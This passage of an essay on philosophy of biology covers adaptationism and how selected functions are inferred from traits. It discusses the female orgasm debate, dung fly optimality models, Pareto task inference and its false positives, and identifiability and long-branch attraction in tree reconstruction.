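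The mosaics in St Mark's fit the triangular spaces because craftsmen made them fit, and the spaces exist because of the arches. The good fit is therefore evidence about the origin of the mosaics but hardly any evidence about the origin of the spaces. The human chin raises the same problem. *Adaptationism and trait individuation* notes that sexual selection has probably affected its shape, while the projecting bone may be a by-product of other changes in the skull and jaw. Whether the chin is an adaptation depends on whether "the chin" means the shape or the projecting bone.

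### Three kinds of adaptationism, or one

Godfrey-Smith divides adaptationism into three positions, none of which implies another. *Empirical adaptationism* holds that selection is powerful and ubiquitous, that variation is subject to few constraints, and that selection alone largely predicts the outcome of evolution. *Explanatory adaptationism* holds that apparent design is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it. *Methodological adaptationism* is the advice to look for adaptation and good design when studying an organism.

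Dawkins can accept that chance explains most genetic variation at the molecular level, because he is interested in apparent design. If selection explained only 1 percent of molecular change, he would say that this was the 1 percent that counted. Williams favoured selective explanations but wanted biologists to resort to adaptation only when they had to. Ernst Mayr, as quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Female Orgasm and the Logic of Evolutionary Hypotheses*, instead recommended that biologists try selection first and turn to other explanations only when all such attempts have failed. The next section describes a test that Orzack and Sober designed for the empirical claim.

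In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick argues that the other two positions depend on the explanatory one. She considers a population divided into partly isolated groups. Chance carries one group across a valley in the fitness landscape, selection takes it up a higher peak, and migrants spread the winning variant everywhere. A model that includes only selection correctly predicts which of the available variants wins, but it does not explain how the population got across the valley or why other variants never became available. An adaptationist can admit that selection explains only which available variant wins, but so can a structuralist, a biologist who studies how development limits the forms that can arise. Or the adaptationist can insist that the question of which variant wins is the one that matters, which is explanatory adaptationism.

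Looking for adaptations first may be the best method for finding them, but it is the best way to begin biology only if finding adaptations is biology's main aim. Novick uses this point to explain why Mayr replied to Gould and Lewontin that all their alternatives were ultimately based on selection and so were legitimate forms of adaptationism. Someone who cares mainly about adaptation is interested in a constraint only for its effect on adaptation.

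Her conclusion depends on her explicit requirement that a view doesn't count as "adaptationism" if a structuralist could accept it. Without that requirement, several separate, modest claims remain, and reverse engineering needs only modest ones. A person can ask what selection favoured in a bluebird without thinking it the most important question about bluebirds. The starting point still matters in practice, because researchers who follow Mayr's advice consider by-products only after every adaptive explanation has failed. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, proposes starting with the neutral question of which evolutionary factors account for a trait's form and distribution.

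### Do traits with the same function look alike?

Haufe's *Perverse engineering*, which came up earlier, is a more direct attack on the inference. Its argument has three premises:

1. Reverse engineering reads a trait's selected function from its observable properties.
2. This works only if all traits selected for the same function share some nontrivial property.
3. They do not.

The word "nontrivial" is needed because all wings selected for flight share the property of having been selected for flight, but that property doesn't help determine whether a given wing was selected for flight. Tooby and Cosmides come close to the assumption Haufe rejects when they write that in systems designed by natural selection "function determines structure".

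Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits, is the natural test of the third premise, and some cases count against it. Bartsch (2023), in *How evolution works*, describes the European mole and the Australian marsupial mole, which independently evolved similar limbs for digging. Gould and Lewontin give a smaller-scale example from the West Indian land snail *Cerion*. Its populations on rocky, windy coasts almost always have white, thick, squat shells, but they develop these three quite specific properties by different routes. There are at least two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas.

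Such moles and snails start from similar bodies, however. The wings of birds, bats and insects have much less in common. A bird's wing is an arm with feathers, a bat's is skin stretched mainly between long fingers, and an insect's has no bones. All are broad, light surfaces that push against air, but Haufe could reply that this is part of what flapping flight requires. Eyes are better evidence for his premise. A human or octopus eye has a single lens that focuses light on a retina, a fly's eye has hundreds of small units, and a nautilus's eye has a pinhole and no lens. Any property they all share would have to be very general, such as having light-sensitive cells and some way to tell where the light comes from.

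The second premise is weaker, because comparing probabilities does not require a shared property. A lens is good evidence that an organ is for seeing rather than hearing, even though a nautilus sees without one. Haufe's objection does apply to anyone who uses a list of design features as a checklist, since an adaptation that is recent or built from old parts may show little economy or precision.

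Robert Richardson, whose complaint about missing evidence in evolutionary psychology came up earlier, takes a middle position. He distinguishes uses of engineering design and holds that their value depends on the analysis and the background knowledge behind it. The least demanding use is to explain how an organism works today. Green, Levy and Bechtel, in *Design sans adaptation*, examine biologists who do this without making claims about the history of selection.

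Engineering can also rule out a proposed function. Herbert Spencer once told Francis Galton that the ridges on fingertips obviously protected the delicate mouths of the sweat glands between them. Galton answered that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but the ducts open along the tops of the ridges. He needed only anatomy to refute Spencer, but to show what selection did favour in fingerprints, he would have needed to know something about ancestors and the variants they competed with.

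### Separating the hypotheses

Biologists get some of that historical knowledge by comparing species, but they have to count how many times a trait evolved rather than how many species have it. Suppose four burrowing animals share a trait that arises in 10 percent of lineages for reasons unrelated to burrowing. If each evolved it separately, the probability that all four have it by coincidence is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they all inherited it from one ancestor, the probability is one in ten. *Homoplasy* (2011) explains that researchers have to place the organisms on the evolutionary tree before they can tell independent origins from inheritance. Humans and a great many other four-limbed animals have two bones in the forearm, mostly because they inherited the same design. Even separate origins may not be wholly independent, since flies, mice and humans use related genes to build their eyes.

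The tree also shows the order in which traits appeared. Sterelny and Griffiths discuss a bird that flies south for the winter, apparently to avoid the cold. They point out that if all its closest relatives live in the south all year, the new behaviour is flying north to feed in summer, and the return journey may be a side effect. The order of traits can also rule out an original function. Feathers that existed before flight cannot have first evolved for it, though the order alone does not show that they evolved for warmth.

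A third method is to change the trait, or the conditions in which it develops, and observe the effect. To test whether a white shell keeps *Cerion* cool, a researcher could paint some shells dark. This would reveal a present effect, which supports a claim about past selection only if the coast and the snails' way of life have stayed much the same. Changing the conditions can show that a good fit between a shape and its surroundings did not come from selection on that shape. Genetically identical members of a coral colony grow into different shapes in different currents, so their genes cannot explain the difference.

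The amount of variation within a species can also suggest whether a trait was selected for. Adolf Seilacher studied a pattern of diverging lines that appears in the ribs, colours and minerals of many molluscs. In many clams the coloured lines are invisible because the animal lives buried or has a thick outer covering. But one species, *Pteria zebra*, lives on the branches of small colonial animals and uses the pattern as camouflage, and its pattern varies much less. Selection seems to have reduced the variation where the pattern was useful, while elsewhere the pattern probably just reflects how shells grow.

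### The dispute over the female orgasm

Variation is also central to a long dispute about why women have orgasms. Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that the explanation is the same as for male nipples. The two sexes share much of their early development, so a trait that selection favours in one can appear in the other without being useful there. Lloyd defended this view in her 2005 book *The Case of the Female Orgasm*. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary, she examined twenty evolutionary accounts and blamed their faults on male-centred thinking and a bias towards adaptation. She did not mean that the trait was unimportant, and Salon's *What is the female orgasm for* (2016) reports that she now tends to call it a "fantastic bonus".

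Puts and Dawood (2006), in *The Evolution of Female Orgasm*, agree with Lloyd that the evidence does not yet establish any adaptive explanation, but think female orgasm looks more like an adaptation than a by-product. They favour the hypothesis that orgasm makes conception more likely with men of high genetic quality. Orgasm releases the hormone oxytocin, which increases contractions of the uterus and can draw a semen-like fluid inward. Robin Baker and Mark Bellis reported that women retained more sperm if they had an orgasm between one minute before and 45 minutes after ejaculation. Randy Thornhill and colleagues took symmetry as a sign of good genes. In their study of 86 couples, women with more symmetrical partners had more orgasms during intercourse, though not from oral sex or masturbation.

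In her *Response to Puts and Dawood*, Lloyd (2006) accepts that the oxytocin research is worth pursuing but finds the chain of evidence incomplete. Women's oxytocin levels before orgasm ranged from 4.9 to 23.6 picograms per millilitre, and the rise with orgasm ranged from 0.2 to 19.3. Sexual excitement alone raises the level, so it is unclear whether the extra rise matters. Nobody had shown that the contractions increase fertility, and sperm that travel quickly may arrive unable to fertilise an egg. Lloyd also rejects Baker and Bellis's statistics, and says the only attempt to replicate Thornhill's study found none of the predicted correlations.

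This argument needs strong evidence for each of its four steps. Orgasm has to move sperm, moving sperm has to raise fertility, the effect has to favour better fathers, and the result has to be more surviving offspring. If each step had a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold would be only 0.24.

Lloyd's best argument is based on how the frequency of orgasm varies among women. If selection had favoured an orgasm that depends on the quality of the partner, most women should have one during some acts of intercourse and not others. In surveys, including Dawood's own, women are instead spread fairly evenly from those who almost never do to those who almost always do, and another 10 percent or more never do. Puts and Dawood reply that running speed and intelligence also vary a lot, although selection has probably favoured both. That answers the claim that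 adaptations cannot vary, but it doesn't explain this particular distribution. Lloyd grants that several different strategies, each favoured in some circumstances, might produce it, and Baker has proposed such an account. The by-product hypothesis doesn't specifically predict a flat curve either, only wide variation.

Both sides also appeal to heritability, the share of differences among individuals that comes from genetic differences. Selection tends to reduce genetic variation, so traits closely tied to reproduction usually have low heritability. Lloyd gives the usual figure as below 0.2, compared with 0.31 to 0.51 for female orgasm in Dawood's twin study. Puts and Dawood answer that ovary size and egg production in fruit flies have heritabilities of 0.2 to 0.3. They add that orgasm is less heritable during intercourse than in other circumstances, which could mean that selection acted on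 it more strongly there. Because these ranges are so close, heritability is weak evidence for either hypothesis.

Some of the disagreement is about what the trait is. Puts and Dawood say that Lloyd concentrates on pelvic physiology and ignores pleasure, which might have encouraged women to choose the same partner again. In a survey of 202 women, 76 percent said orgasm with a partner was somewhat or very important, though this does not show that orgasm affected how many children their ancestors had. *Objectivity and orgasm* (2020) also attributes errors in this research to an imprecise definition of the trait. It argues that Lloyd's by-product account is itself male-centred, though the account could be male-centred and still be true.

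Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner think both sides have focused too narrowly on humans. *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology* describes their proposal that orgasm and ovulation were physiologically linked in early mammals and later separated. Rabbits still ovulate in response to mating. According to PBS's *Rabbit study hints at the origins of the female orgasm*, Pavličev's team gave twelve female rabbits two weeks of fluoxetine, an antidepressant that delays or prevents orgasm in many people, and then mated them all with one male. The drug reduced ovulation. When the researchers triggered ovulation with an agent, fluoxetine made no significant difference, which Cosmos' *Human female orgasm mystery cracked* reports as a sign that the drug works through the brain.

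Lloyd called this a great experimental test, according to the Yale Daily News, but she also asked why such drugs reduce ejaculation in men. Her question points to a weakness in the experiment, because a drug that dampens sexual reflexes in general could affect both ovulation in rabbits and orgasm in women even if the two had no common origin. Neuroskeptic (2019), in *A Frank Look at Female Orgasms and Rabbits*, called the paper "very weak".

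If Pavličev and Wagner are right, the female orgasm began as part of an adaptation and outlasted its first function, as the appendix did. Technology Networks' *Researchers Discover a Possible Origin of the Female Orgasm* raises the question of why it survived the loss of that function. It may have survived because females share its development with males. Symons's comparison with the male nipple would then explain why the trait persisted but not how it began.

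## Optimal under constraints: measuring a hidden quantity from a trait

Even when selection acted on a trait directly, the trait may fall short of the best version available. Inferring a cause from the trait requires knowing how far short it falls, which is the premise of Fit. Biologists test Fit with optimality models. They list the animal's *options*, choose a *currency* (the quantity that the best option maximises, such as food gathered per hour), and state the *constraints* that determine how much of the currency each option yields. They then calculate the best option and compare it with what the animal does.

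A biologist who assumes Fit can also run such a model in reverse and calculate an unmeasured constraint from the animal's behaviour. Geoff Parker's work on dung flies is a standard example of the forward calculation, and its numbers are simple enough to illustrate the reverse one.

### How long should a dung fly mate?

Yellow dung flies lay their eggs in fresh cattle dung. Males gather within minutes of a dropping landing and seize females as they arrive. Mating lasts about 36 minutes, and the male then guards the female from on her back while she lays. Parker, who began studying the flies in the 1960s, wanted to explain why males mate for that long rather than for ten minutes or two hours.

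Nearly every female that arrives already carries sperm from earlier matings, so a male has to displace his rivals' sperm. Parker measured how well males did this by irradiating some of them with cobalt-60. Their sperm could still fertilise eggs, but those eggs did not hatch, so he could tell which eggs the irradiated males had fertilised. Parker (2021), in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, recalls that a male fertilised more eggs the longer he mated, and that the last male to mate fertilised over 80 percent of the eggs on average.

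Each extra minute of mating gains the male less than the one before. Suppose the female's sperm store has a fixed volume, and incoming sperm mix with the contents and push out an equal amount. The rivals' sperm then decline at a rate proportional to how much is left. After *t* minutes a fraction e^(−ct) remains, where *c* is the rate of displacement, and the new male fertilises a share 1 − e^(−ct) of the eggs.

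Mating for longer also delays the search for the next female. If finding and guarding each mate takes *s* minutes, a male's rate of gain is

R(t) = (1 − e^(−ct)) / (s + t).

The options are the possible values of *t*, the currency is eggs fertilised per minute, and the constraints are the displacement curve and the time *s*. At the best *t*, the derivative of R is zero, so c e^(−ct) (s + t) = 1 − e^(−ct). Multiplying both sides by e^(ct) and rearranging gives

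e^(ct) = 1 + c(s + t).

With *c* = 0.0635 per minute and *s* = 156 minutes, both sides equal about 13.5 when *t* is 41. At 41 minutes, another minute of mating would bring the male about 0.47 percent of the female's eggs, which equals his average gain per minute over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. After that, he does better by leaving. This calculation applies the marginal value theorem, which biologists first used to predict when a foraging animal should leave a patch of food. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives the model's prediction as 42 minutes, compared with an observed time of around 36.

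How long a male should mate also depends on how long other males mate. Parker's first model included this effect. The later model that predicted 42 minutes left it out, but adding it back made little difference.

The agreement is good, but it depends heavily on the displacement curve. With *c* at 0.0635, a male who mates for 36 minutes fertilises 90 percent of the eggs, whereas Simmons and colleagues put the last male's average share at about 80 percent. Fitting the curve to 80 percent at 36 minutes would lower *c* to about 0.045 and raise the predicted mating time to 52 minutes. That average is a poor point to fit a curve to, because it combines males of different sizes and matings of different lengths. Still, this sensitivity to the curve makes a single prediction within five or six minutes of the observed time less impressive.

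Differences among the flies provide better evidence. A small male transfers sperm more slowly, which lowers his *c*, and wins fewer fights over females, which raises his *s*. Both changes lengthen his best mating time. If *x* = *ct*, the equation becomes e^x = 1 + cs + x, so the share of eggs he should fertilise depends only on the product *cs*. With invented values, a small male with *c* = 0.05 and *s* = 200 should mate for 52 minutes and fertilise 93 percent of the eggs. A large male with *c* = 0.08 and *s* = 120 should mate for 32 minutes and fertilise 92 percent. Simmons and colleagues report that smaller males in real flies do mate for longer and gain about the same share. Males also mate for longer with larger females, which carry more eggs, and a later version of the model predicts both the average time and how steeply it rises with the female's size.

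None of this work identified genes that affect mating time. Sober points out that many evolutionary biologists still took Parker's model seriously, just as they had taken seriously Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio, which also had no genetic evidence behind it. Both models assume that inheritance somehow supplied the variants required for selection. A close match between prediction and behaviour gives that assumption some indirect support.

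### Running the calculation backwards

Suppose that nobody had timed the males' searches, and a biologist tried to work out *s* from the 36-minute matings. Rearranging the equation gives

s = (e^(ct) − 1) / c − t.

The observed mating time, *t* = 36 minutes, is 12 percent below the predicted 41 minutes. But with *c* = 0.0635, the searching and guarding time *s* inferred from it is about 103 minutes, 34 percent below the actual 156.

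The error grows because the best mating time responds only weakly to *s*. Near 41 minutes, it rises by one minute for every 12.5 minutes added to searching and guarding. The forward prediction is therefore robust to mistakes in *s*, but when we work backward, a one-minute mistake in *t* shifts the inferred *s* by 12.5 minutes.

A male's success also changes little when his mating time is close to the optimum. The table shows how well a male would do with various mating times if *s* is really 156 minutes, and what value of *s* a biologist would infer from each time by assuming it was optimal.

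| Mating time (minutes) | Share of eggs fertilised | Rate of gain compared with the best | Inferred *s* (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 87% | 20 |
| 30 | 85% | 97% | 60 |
| 36 | 90% | 99.5% | 103 |
| 41 | 93% | 100% | 156 |
| 50 | 96% | 99% | 311 |
| 60 | 98% | 96% | 635 |

Between 30 and 60 minutes, the male's rate of gain stays within 4 percent of its maximum, while the inferred *s* increases more than tenfold. A male who stops at 36 minutes loses less than half a percent. Selection against such a small loss is weak, so chance, a recent change in the number of flies or a minor disadvantage missing from the model could keep the average away from 41 minutes. Any such deviation would appear in the backward calculation as a difference in searching time.

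Other explanations of the gap are just as easy to find. Raising *c* by a fifth, to about 0.076, would make 36 minutes optimal without any change in *s*. The model also assumes that the male decides when to stop. But females lose time by mating too, and those that have finished laying shake violently and shorten a mating by about 15 minutes. If females that are ready to lay have even a little influence, 36 minutes may be a compromise.

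The model may also assume the wrong currency, meaning the quantity that the animal maximises. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* (1994) assumes that a male maximises his success per day, given his remaining sperm, the time of day and how often he meets females. A 1992 model by Parker instead assumes that he maximises his success over a mating period of many days. The two models explained the available data equally well.

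The mating time still rules out some values of *s*. If a male needed only 20 minutes to find and guard a female, he should mate for 20 minutes, and mating for 36 would lose him about a tenth of his rate of gain. To measure *s* more precisely, a biologist would want a trait that changes a lot when *s* changes and for which errors greatly reduce fitness.

### Is selection enough?

Critics of optimality models complain that people who use them assume that traits are optimal. *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober, 1994) reports that users deny this but admit to assuming that the traits have adaptive explanations. Orzack and Sober proposed a test in which optimality is a possible result rather than an assumption.

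The test compares two models of the same trait. The "censored" model includes only natural selection, while the "uncensored" model adds other influences, such as chance or limits imposed by the trait's genetics or development. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, the censored model must match the data quantitatively and fit the individuals in a population equally well. If it meets both conditions and the uncensored model fails at least one, the biologist can conclude that selection is a sufficient explanation and that the trait is locally optimal.

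Quantitative accuracy matters because many hypotheses could predict that small males mate for longer, but few would predict how much longer. The requirement about individuals matters because averages can mislead. A population could average 36 minutes because half the males mate for 26 and half for 46, with none near the optimum. Males may still differ in behaviour if each does what is best for his size. An early model of the effect of male size in dung flies would have had trouble meeting this requirement, because it fitted most males well but predicted much longer matings for the smallest ones than biologists observed.

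Orzack and Sober wanted biologists to run this test on many traits and species to find out how often selection is enough. They found only four analyses in the literature that reported both quantitative fit and differences among individuals, and Parker's was not one of them. Choosing a fair sample would also be difficult, because nobody has a list of all traits to draw from. It isn't clear, for example, whether the time a male dung fly spends with a virgin and the time he spends with a mated female are one trait or two.

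Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that local optimality and the importance of selection are different claims, so a test of one should not rely on a model of the other. Selection has kept the sickle-cell gene common, for example, without producing an optimal result. They also called the use of optimality models "theft", because they thought such models conflict with universal features of organisms' biology.

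Orzack and Sober defended their test the same year. Their definition of adaptationism answers the first complaint, because it requires both that selection is sufficient and that most traits are locally optimal. On this definition, the sickle-cell gene counts against adaptationism even though selection was important, which seems right. Someone who only wants to know whether selection mattered needs a different test.

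Brandon and Rausher also disputed how the test compares the two models' accuracy, and this problem is harder to solve. As Godfrey-Smith observes, the models usually differ in complexity, and a more complex model tends to fit better even when its extra parts are spurious. If the censored model is a special case of the uncensored one, with the other influences set to zero, the uncensored model can never fit the same data worse. Anyone could add an adjustable constraint to Parker's model and tune that constraint until the model predicted exactly 36 minutes. The comparison therefore needs either new data or a penalty for each adjustable quantity.

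Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, thinks the dispute focuses on an unusual use of these models. In what she calls the strong use, a biologist claims that selection was the only important influence on the outcome. In the more common weak use, the biologist claims only that the model represents selection's role accurately, whatever else affected the outcome. The weak use is enough to support the claim that dung flies evolved under selection for fertilising eggs quickly. It isn't enough to calculate *s* from the mating time, because every influence missing from the model then causes an error in *s*.

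### When a prediction fails

People who disagree about adaptationism react differently when a model's prediction is wrong. An empirical adaptationist will reject that model and build another, perhaps with a new constraint. A pluralist, who thinks other causes often matter as much as selection, may take the failure as evidence against it. A methodological adaptationist can accept either conclusion.

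Those who treat constraints as rival explanations, not just background, can argue that a constraint makes a difference to what evolves, and that making a difference is enough to count as a cause. Roger Sansom suggests comparing lineages that have a constraint with lineages that lack it. If their traits differ and other things are equal, the constraint had an effect.

Ron Amundson distinguishes two kinds of constraint. A *constraint on adaptation* keeps a population from reaching a better form because the intermediate forms are worse, so selection acts against them. A *constraint on form* means that development cannot produce the variant at all. Optimality models are good at revealing constraints on adaptation, since a persistent gap between predicted and observed behaviour suggests that something is preventing the optimum. Biologists usually have to study embryos and genes to find constraints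 on form.

The backward inference works with either view of constraints, because it compares pairs of objective and constraint. The danger is that someone adds a constraint only because the prediction failed.

The dung fly research includes a good example of legitimately adding a constraint. The model that failed for the smallest males assumed that incoming sperm push rival sperm straight out of the female's stores. Researchers then examined the females' tissues and tracked sperm with isotopes. They found that sperm first enter a chamber called the bursa, and that movements of the female's ducts carry them into the stores. A simulation using this two-stage transfer and measured quantities predicted mating times close to those observed for males of every size. The evidence for the new constraint came from anatomy and labelled sperm, so it did not depend on the mating times the constraint was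 meant to explain.

The explanation of how males treat virgins is less secure. A virgin carries no rival sperm, so a male gains eggs from her much faster. In one version of the model, his optimal mating time is about 11 minutes with a virgin and 42 with a mated female, but males spend about as long with both. Males may be unable to tell them apart, which is plausible because only about 3 percent of the females arriving at dung are virgins, so selection for recognising them would be weak. But the main evidence for this is the failed prediction itself, and males may simply not mate with virgins for the optimal time. It would help to test whether males respond differently to virgins in some other way.

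The predicted length of matings away from dung depends on an assumption about how males search. If every male meets virgins equally often at dung and away from it, matings away from dung should be shorter, because the female will probably mate again before she lays. If searching elsewhere is an alternative tactic, they should probably be longer, because females may take longer to find. In experiments without dung, matings lasted 10 percent longer. That agrees with the second assumption but gives the model little support until somebody independently finds out where males search and where the virgins are.

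A constraint added after a failure should therefore have independent evidence or lead to a new prediction that could turn out false. Its size should also come from measurement. Changing *s* from 156 minutes to 103 would remove the gap in Parker's model, but his field data on how long males search and guard do not justify the change.

### Inferring tasks from the shape of the data

Parker chose the currency himself and measured the constraints. Pareto task inference, or ParTI, is more ambitious because researchers use it to try to discover, from trait measurements alone, what organisms were selected to do. It grew out of a 2012 paper by Oren Shoval, Uri Alon and colleagues.

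Their theory starts from the fact that no body is best at everything. A beak cannot be ideal for both cracking seeds and picking up insects. A form is *Pareto optimal* if no change could improve it at one task without making it worse at another, and the set of all such forms is the *Pareto front*. Suppose two measurements describe a beak, the ideal seed-cracker is at (0, 0), the ideal insect-picker is at (10, 0), and a beak gets worse at a task the further it is from the ideal for that task. A beak at (5, 3) is about 5.8 units from both ideals, while one at (5, 0) is 5 units from both, so the second is better at both tasks and selection should favour it.

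The same reasoning applies to any bird off the line between the ideals. Birds from different habitats should therefore fall at different points on the line, depending on which task matters more where they live. *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space* shows more generally that every form on the front is a weighted average of the ideal forms, called archetypes, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. With three tasks the front is a triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron.

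An investigator can then reason backwards from the shape. If the data fill a triangle, there were three tasks, and the species near each corner suggest what they were. *The Mass-Longevity Triangle*, which applies the method to mammals and birds, notes that the investigator doesn't need to know the tasks in advance. The ParTI program reduces the measurements to a few dimensions and fits a shape with corners. It then shuffles the traits among the organisms many times and compares the fit of the real data with that of each shuffled set. If the real data fit better than at least 95 percent of the shuffled sets, the program counts the shape as significant.

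*Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (Sun and Zhang, 2021) lists six assumptions behind the theory. One is a strong version of Fit: organisms have already evolved to the optimum for their own environments. Under the theory, optimised organisms will form a triangle if all six assumptions hold. A triangle does not by itself show that the organisms are optimised, so Sun and Zhang checked how often the program finds a triangle when there was no optimisation.

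They simulated 100 traits drifting at random along an evolutionary tree of 100 species and repeated this 100 times with different trees. ParTI found a significant front in 75 of the 100 data sets, where an unbiased test should have found about five. They then gave the species random yes-or-no features and looked for features unusually common near each corner, a check meant to catch spurious results. In 72 of the 75 cases, every corner had distinctive features. When they used trees on which all species were equally related, ParTI found no significant fronts.

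Shared ancestry can produce such results because relatives resemble each other. Sun and Zhang also simulated 1,000 people from three partly separate populations, again without selection on the traits. The people formed three clusters that looked like the corners of a triangle, and ParTI found a significant front more than 95 percent of the time. Shuffling the traits breaks up the clusters, so the unshuffled data fit a triangle better than the shuffled data for a reason unrelated to tasks.

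These rates show that a significant triangle is weak evidence of optimisation if nobody controls for ancestry. Suppose optimised traits always give a significant result, and the probability of optimisation starts at 50 percent. A significant triangle would raise that probability to 95 percent if the false-positive rate were 5 percent, but only to 57 percent if the rate were 75 percent.

Sun and Zhang also complain that users have too many choices in preparing their data. They simulated random traits for 1,000 unrelated individuals, and the false-positive rate was 4 percent. They then tried ten cutoffs for discarding traits with low averages or little variation, which required 40 analyses of each data set. At least one analysis was significant in 81 percent of the data sets.

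Sun and Zhang also tried ParTI on real cells that should not have been optimal. Experimenters had deleted a different gene from each of 1,484 yeast strains, which had not had time to adapt to the loss. ParTI still found a triangle in their gene activity (P = 0.002), with plausible tasks at the corners: the work of mitochondria, carbohydrate metabolism and protein synthesis. It found a very similar triangle in repeated measurements of the normal strain. Sun and Zhang suspected differences between experimental batches and their own choices in preparing the data, since the result became significant only after they had tried a couple of methods. They concluded that biologists should regard almost all published ParTI fronts as false until a reliable method confirms them.

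Alon's group called the criticisms baseless. *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* (Adler, Tendler and colleagues, 2022) introduced a control for ancestry called SibSwap, which shuffles each trait only among species that share an immediate ancestor on the tree. This preserves most of the similarity between related species, so a triangle that comes from ancestry alone should still appear in the shuffled data. In simulations of random drift, SibSwap correctly rejected such triangles. Two published triangles passed the test, one for body mass and lifespan (P = 0.024) and one for the shells of ammonites, extinct relatives of squid (P = 0.012).

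Both had failed an earlier control for ancestry, the flipping t-ratio test. Adler and colleagues argue that this test is defective because it creates trait values far outside the real range and triangles on average 13 times too large. They also point out that only five genera of ammonites survived a mass extinction 359 million years ago and only two survived a later one, 252 million years ago, and that each time their descendants refilled the same triangle.

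To account for population structure, they shuffled traits only within each group. Sun and Zhang's simulated populations then no longer gave a significant result (P = 0.09), but data from human brain tumours still did (P < 0.001). In response to the complaint about data preparation, they said any method would look bad if someone tried many settings and kept the best. They added that their own group published only results that held up under different reasonable choices. They suggested that the repeated yeast cultures had grown in slightly different conditions and had adjusted their gene activity adaptively. Among the 703 deletion strains that clearly differed from normal yeast, ParTI found no significant triangle (P = 0.64).

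SibSwap is an improvement, and it makes ancestry alone an unlikely explanation of those two triangles. The suggestion about the yeast is weaker, since Adler and colleagues made it after seeing the triangle and say they would want independent tests before publishing it. SibSwap also cannot establish that a triangle reflects tasks. A low P value means that close relatives combine their traits in a way that fits the triangle better than random combinations would. Limits on which shells can grow might also produce straight edges, and ammonites would fill the same space after an extinction if the survivors passed on the same limits. Separating tasks from constraints requires measuring how well the forms near each corner perform the proposed task, and how well hypothetical forms outside the triangle would perform it.

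Biologists have kept using the method without settling the dispute. *Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass* adopted SibSwap for a tree with 1,345 tips. *Pareto optimality reveals an atlas of cellular archetypes* found significant shapes in 82 of 110 human cell types and estimated that about seven of the 82 were false positives. That estimate covers only shapes that are not real features of the data, and a real shape can still have a cause other than optimisation. *ParTIpy*, a newer software package for the same analysis, is based on the assumption that evolution drives organisms towards Pareto optimality.

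## Identifiability: when different causes give the same output

A triangle of ammonite shells could come from three tasks or from limits on how shells grow. If both explanations predicted the same triangle, with the same share of shells in every part of it, measuring more shells would not help us choose between them.

Let P_θ be the probability distribution over outputs when the hidden cause is θ. Two causes θ and θ′ are *observationally equivalent* if P_θ = P_θ′, meaning that they give every possible output the same probability. The cause is *identifiable* if no two different candidates are observationally equivalent. When equivalent candidates differ only by some change, such as a change of units, researchers often settle for identifying the cause "up to" that change. Identifiability depends on which candidates researchers consider and which outputs they record, so adding a candidate can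 destroy it and recording another kind of output can restore it.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart. If a quantity has the same value for every hypothesis in the class, an investigator can learn that quantity without learning which hypothesis is true.

Non-identifiability, unlike noise, can't be reduced by repeating the same measurement. Suppose a jar of honey weighs 700 grams in total, and each reading on a kitchen scale is off by about 10 grams at random. Averaging 100 readings reduces this noise to a typical error of 1 gram. But the amount of honey is not identifiable even from a million readings, because 400 grams of honey in a 300-gram jar weighs the same as 500 grams in a 200-gram jar.

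Now suppose the jar weighs 200 grams but the cook believes it weighs 300. As she takes more readings, her estimate of the honey settles on 400 grams, which is 100 grams too low. Her method is *inconsistent*, because the estimate does not approach the truth as data accumulate. Inconsistency is the hardest of these problems to notice, since the spread of the estimates shrinks just as it would if the method worked.

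### Long-branch attraction

Felsenstein (1978) proved in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* that parsimony, a popular way of reconstructing evolutionary trees, can be inconsistent. Parsimony chooses the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes to explain the species' traits.

His simplest case has three species, A, B and C, of which A and B are the closest relatives. Each trait starts in an old state and may change to a new one, but never back. The branches to A and C are long, or evolution along them is fast, so a trait has a fairly high probability P of changing on each. It has a low probability Q of changing on the branch to B, and the same probability on the short branch that A and B share.

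Parsimony can learn only from traits whose new state appears in exactly two species, because every other pattern needs equally many changes on every tree. A trait that A and B share counts in favour of the true tree, and a trait that A and C share counts in favour of a tree that wrongly pairs them. If no trait changes before the first split, the probabilities are

P(A and B only) = (1 − P)[Q + (1 − Q)PQ],

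P(A and C only) = P²(1 − Q)².

With P = 0.4 and Q = 0.1, about 8.2 percent of traits support the true tree and 13.0 percent support the wrong pairing of A with C. The wrong tree beats the true one roughly 83 percent of the time in a sample of 100 traits, and more than 99.9 percent of the time in a sample of 1,000. As traits are added, parsimony becomes, in Felsenstein's words, "increasingly certain to give the wrong answer". When Q is small, this error, which biologists call long-branch attraction, happens if P² exceeds about Q, meaning that two separate changes on the long branches are more probable than one change on the short stretch.

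Haber, in *Positively Misleading Errors*, illustrates this problem with imaginary sheep. A valley population splits into two species, and part of each then moves into the mountains and becomes a species of its own. Life at high altitude makes the two mountain species look alike. A biologist who groups the sheep by similarity will wrongly pair the two mountain species, and more measurements will only add support for that grouping.

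The tree in Felsenstein's example is identifiable. Maximum likelihood picks the tree and the probabilities of change that make the observed traits most probable, and it converges on the right tree from the same traits if its model of evolution is correct. Felsenstein admitted that biologists would hardly ever have a model they could believe. He also allowed that readers might find the conditions under which parsimony fails so extreme that they would take his result as a defence of parsimony. Haber notes that parsimony can outperform other methods under different conditions.

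Gautheron lists wrong modelling assumptions and non-identifiability as separate difficulties, and they need different remedies. Someone who suspects a wrong assumption can analyse the same data with a method that makes a different assumption. If two causes are observationally equivalent, telling them apart requires a different kind of data or an extra assumption.

### What a bid reveals

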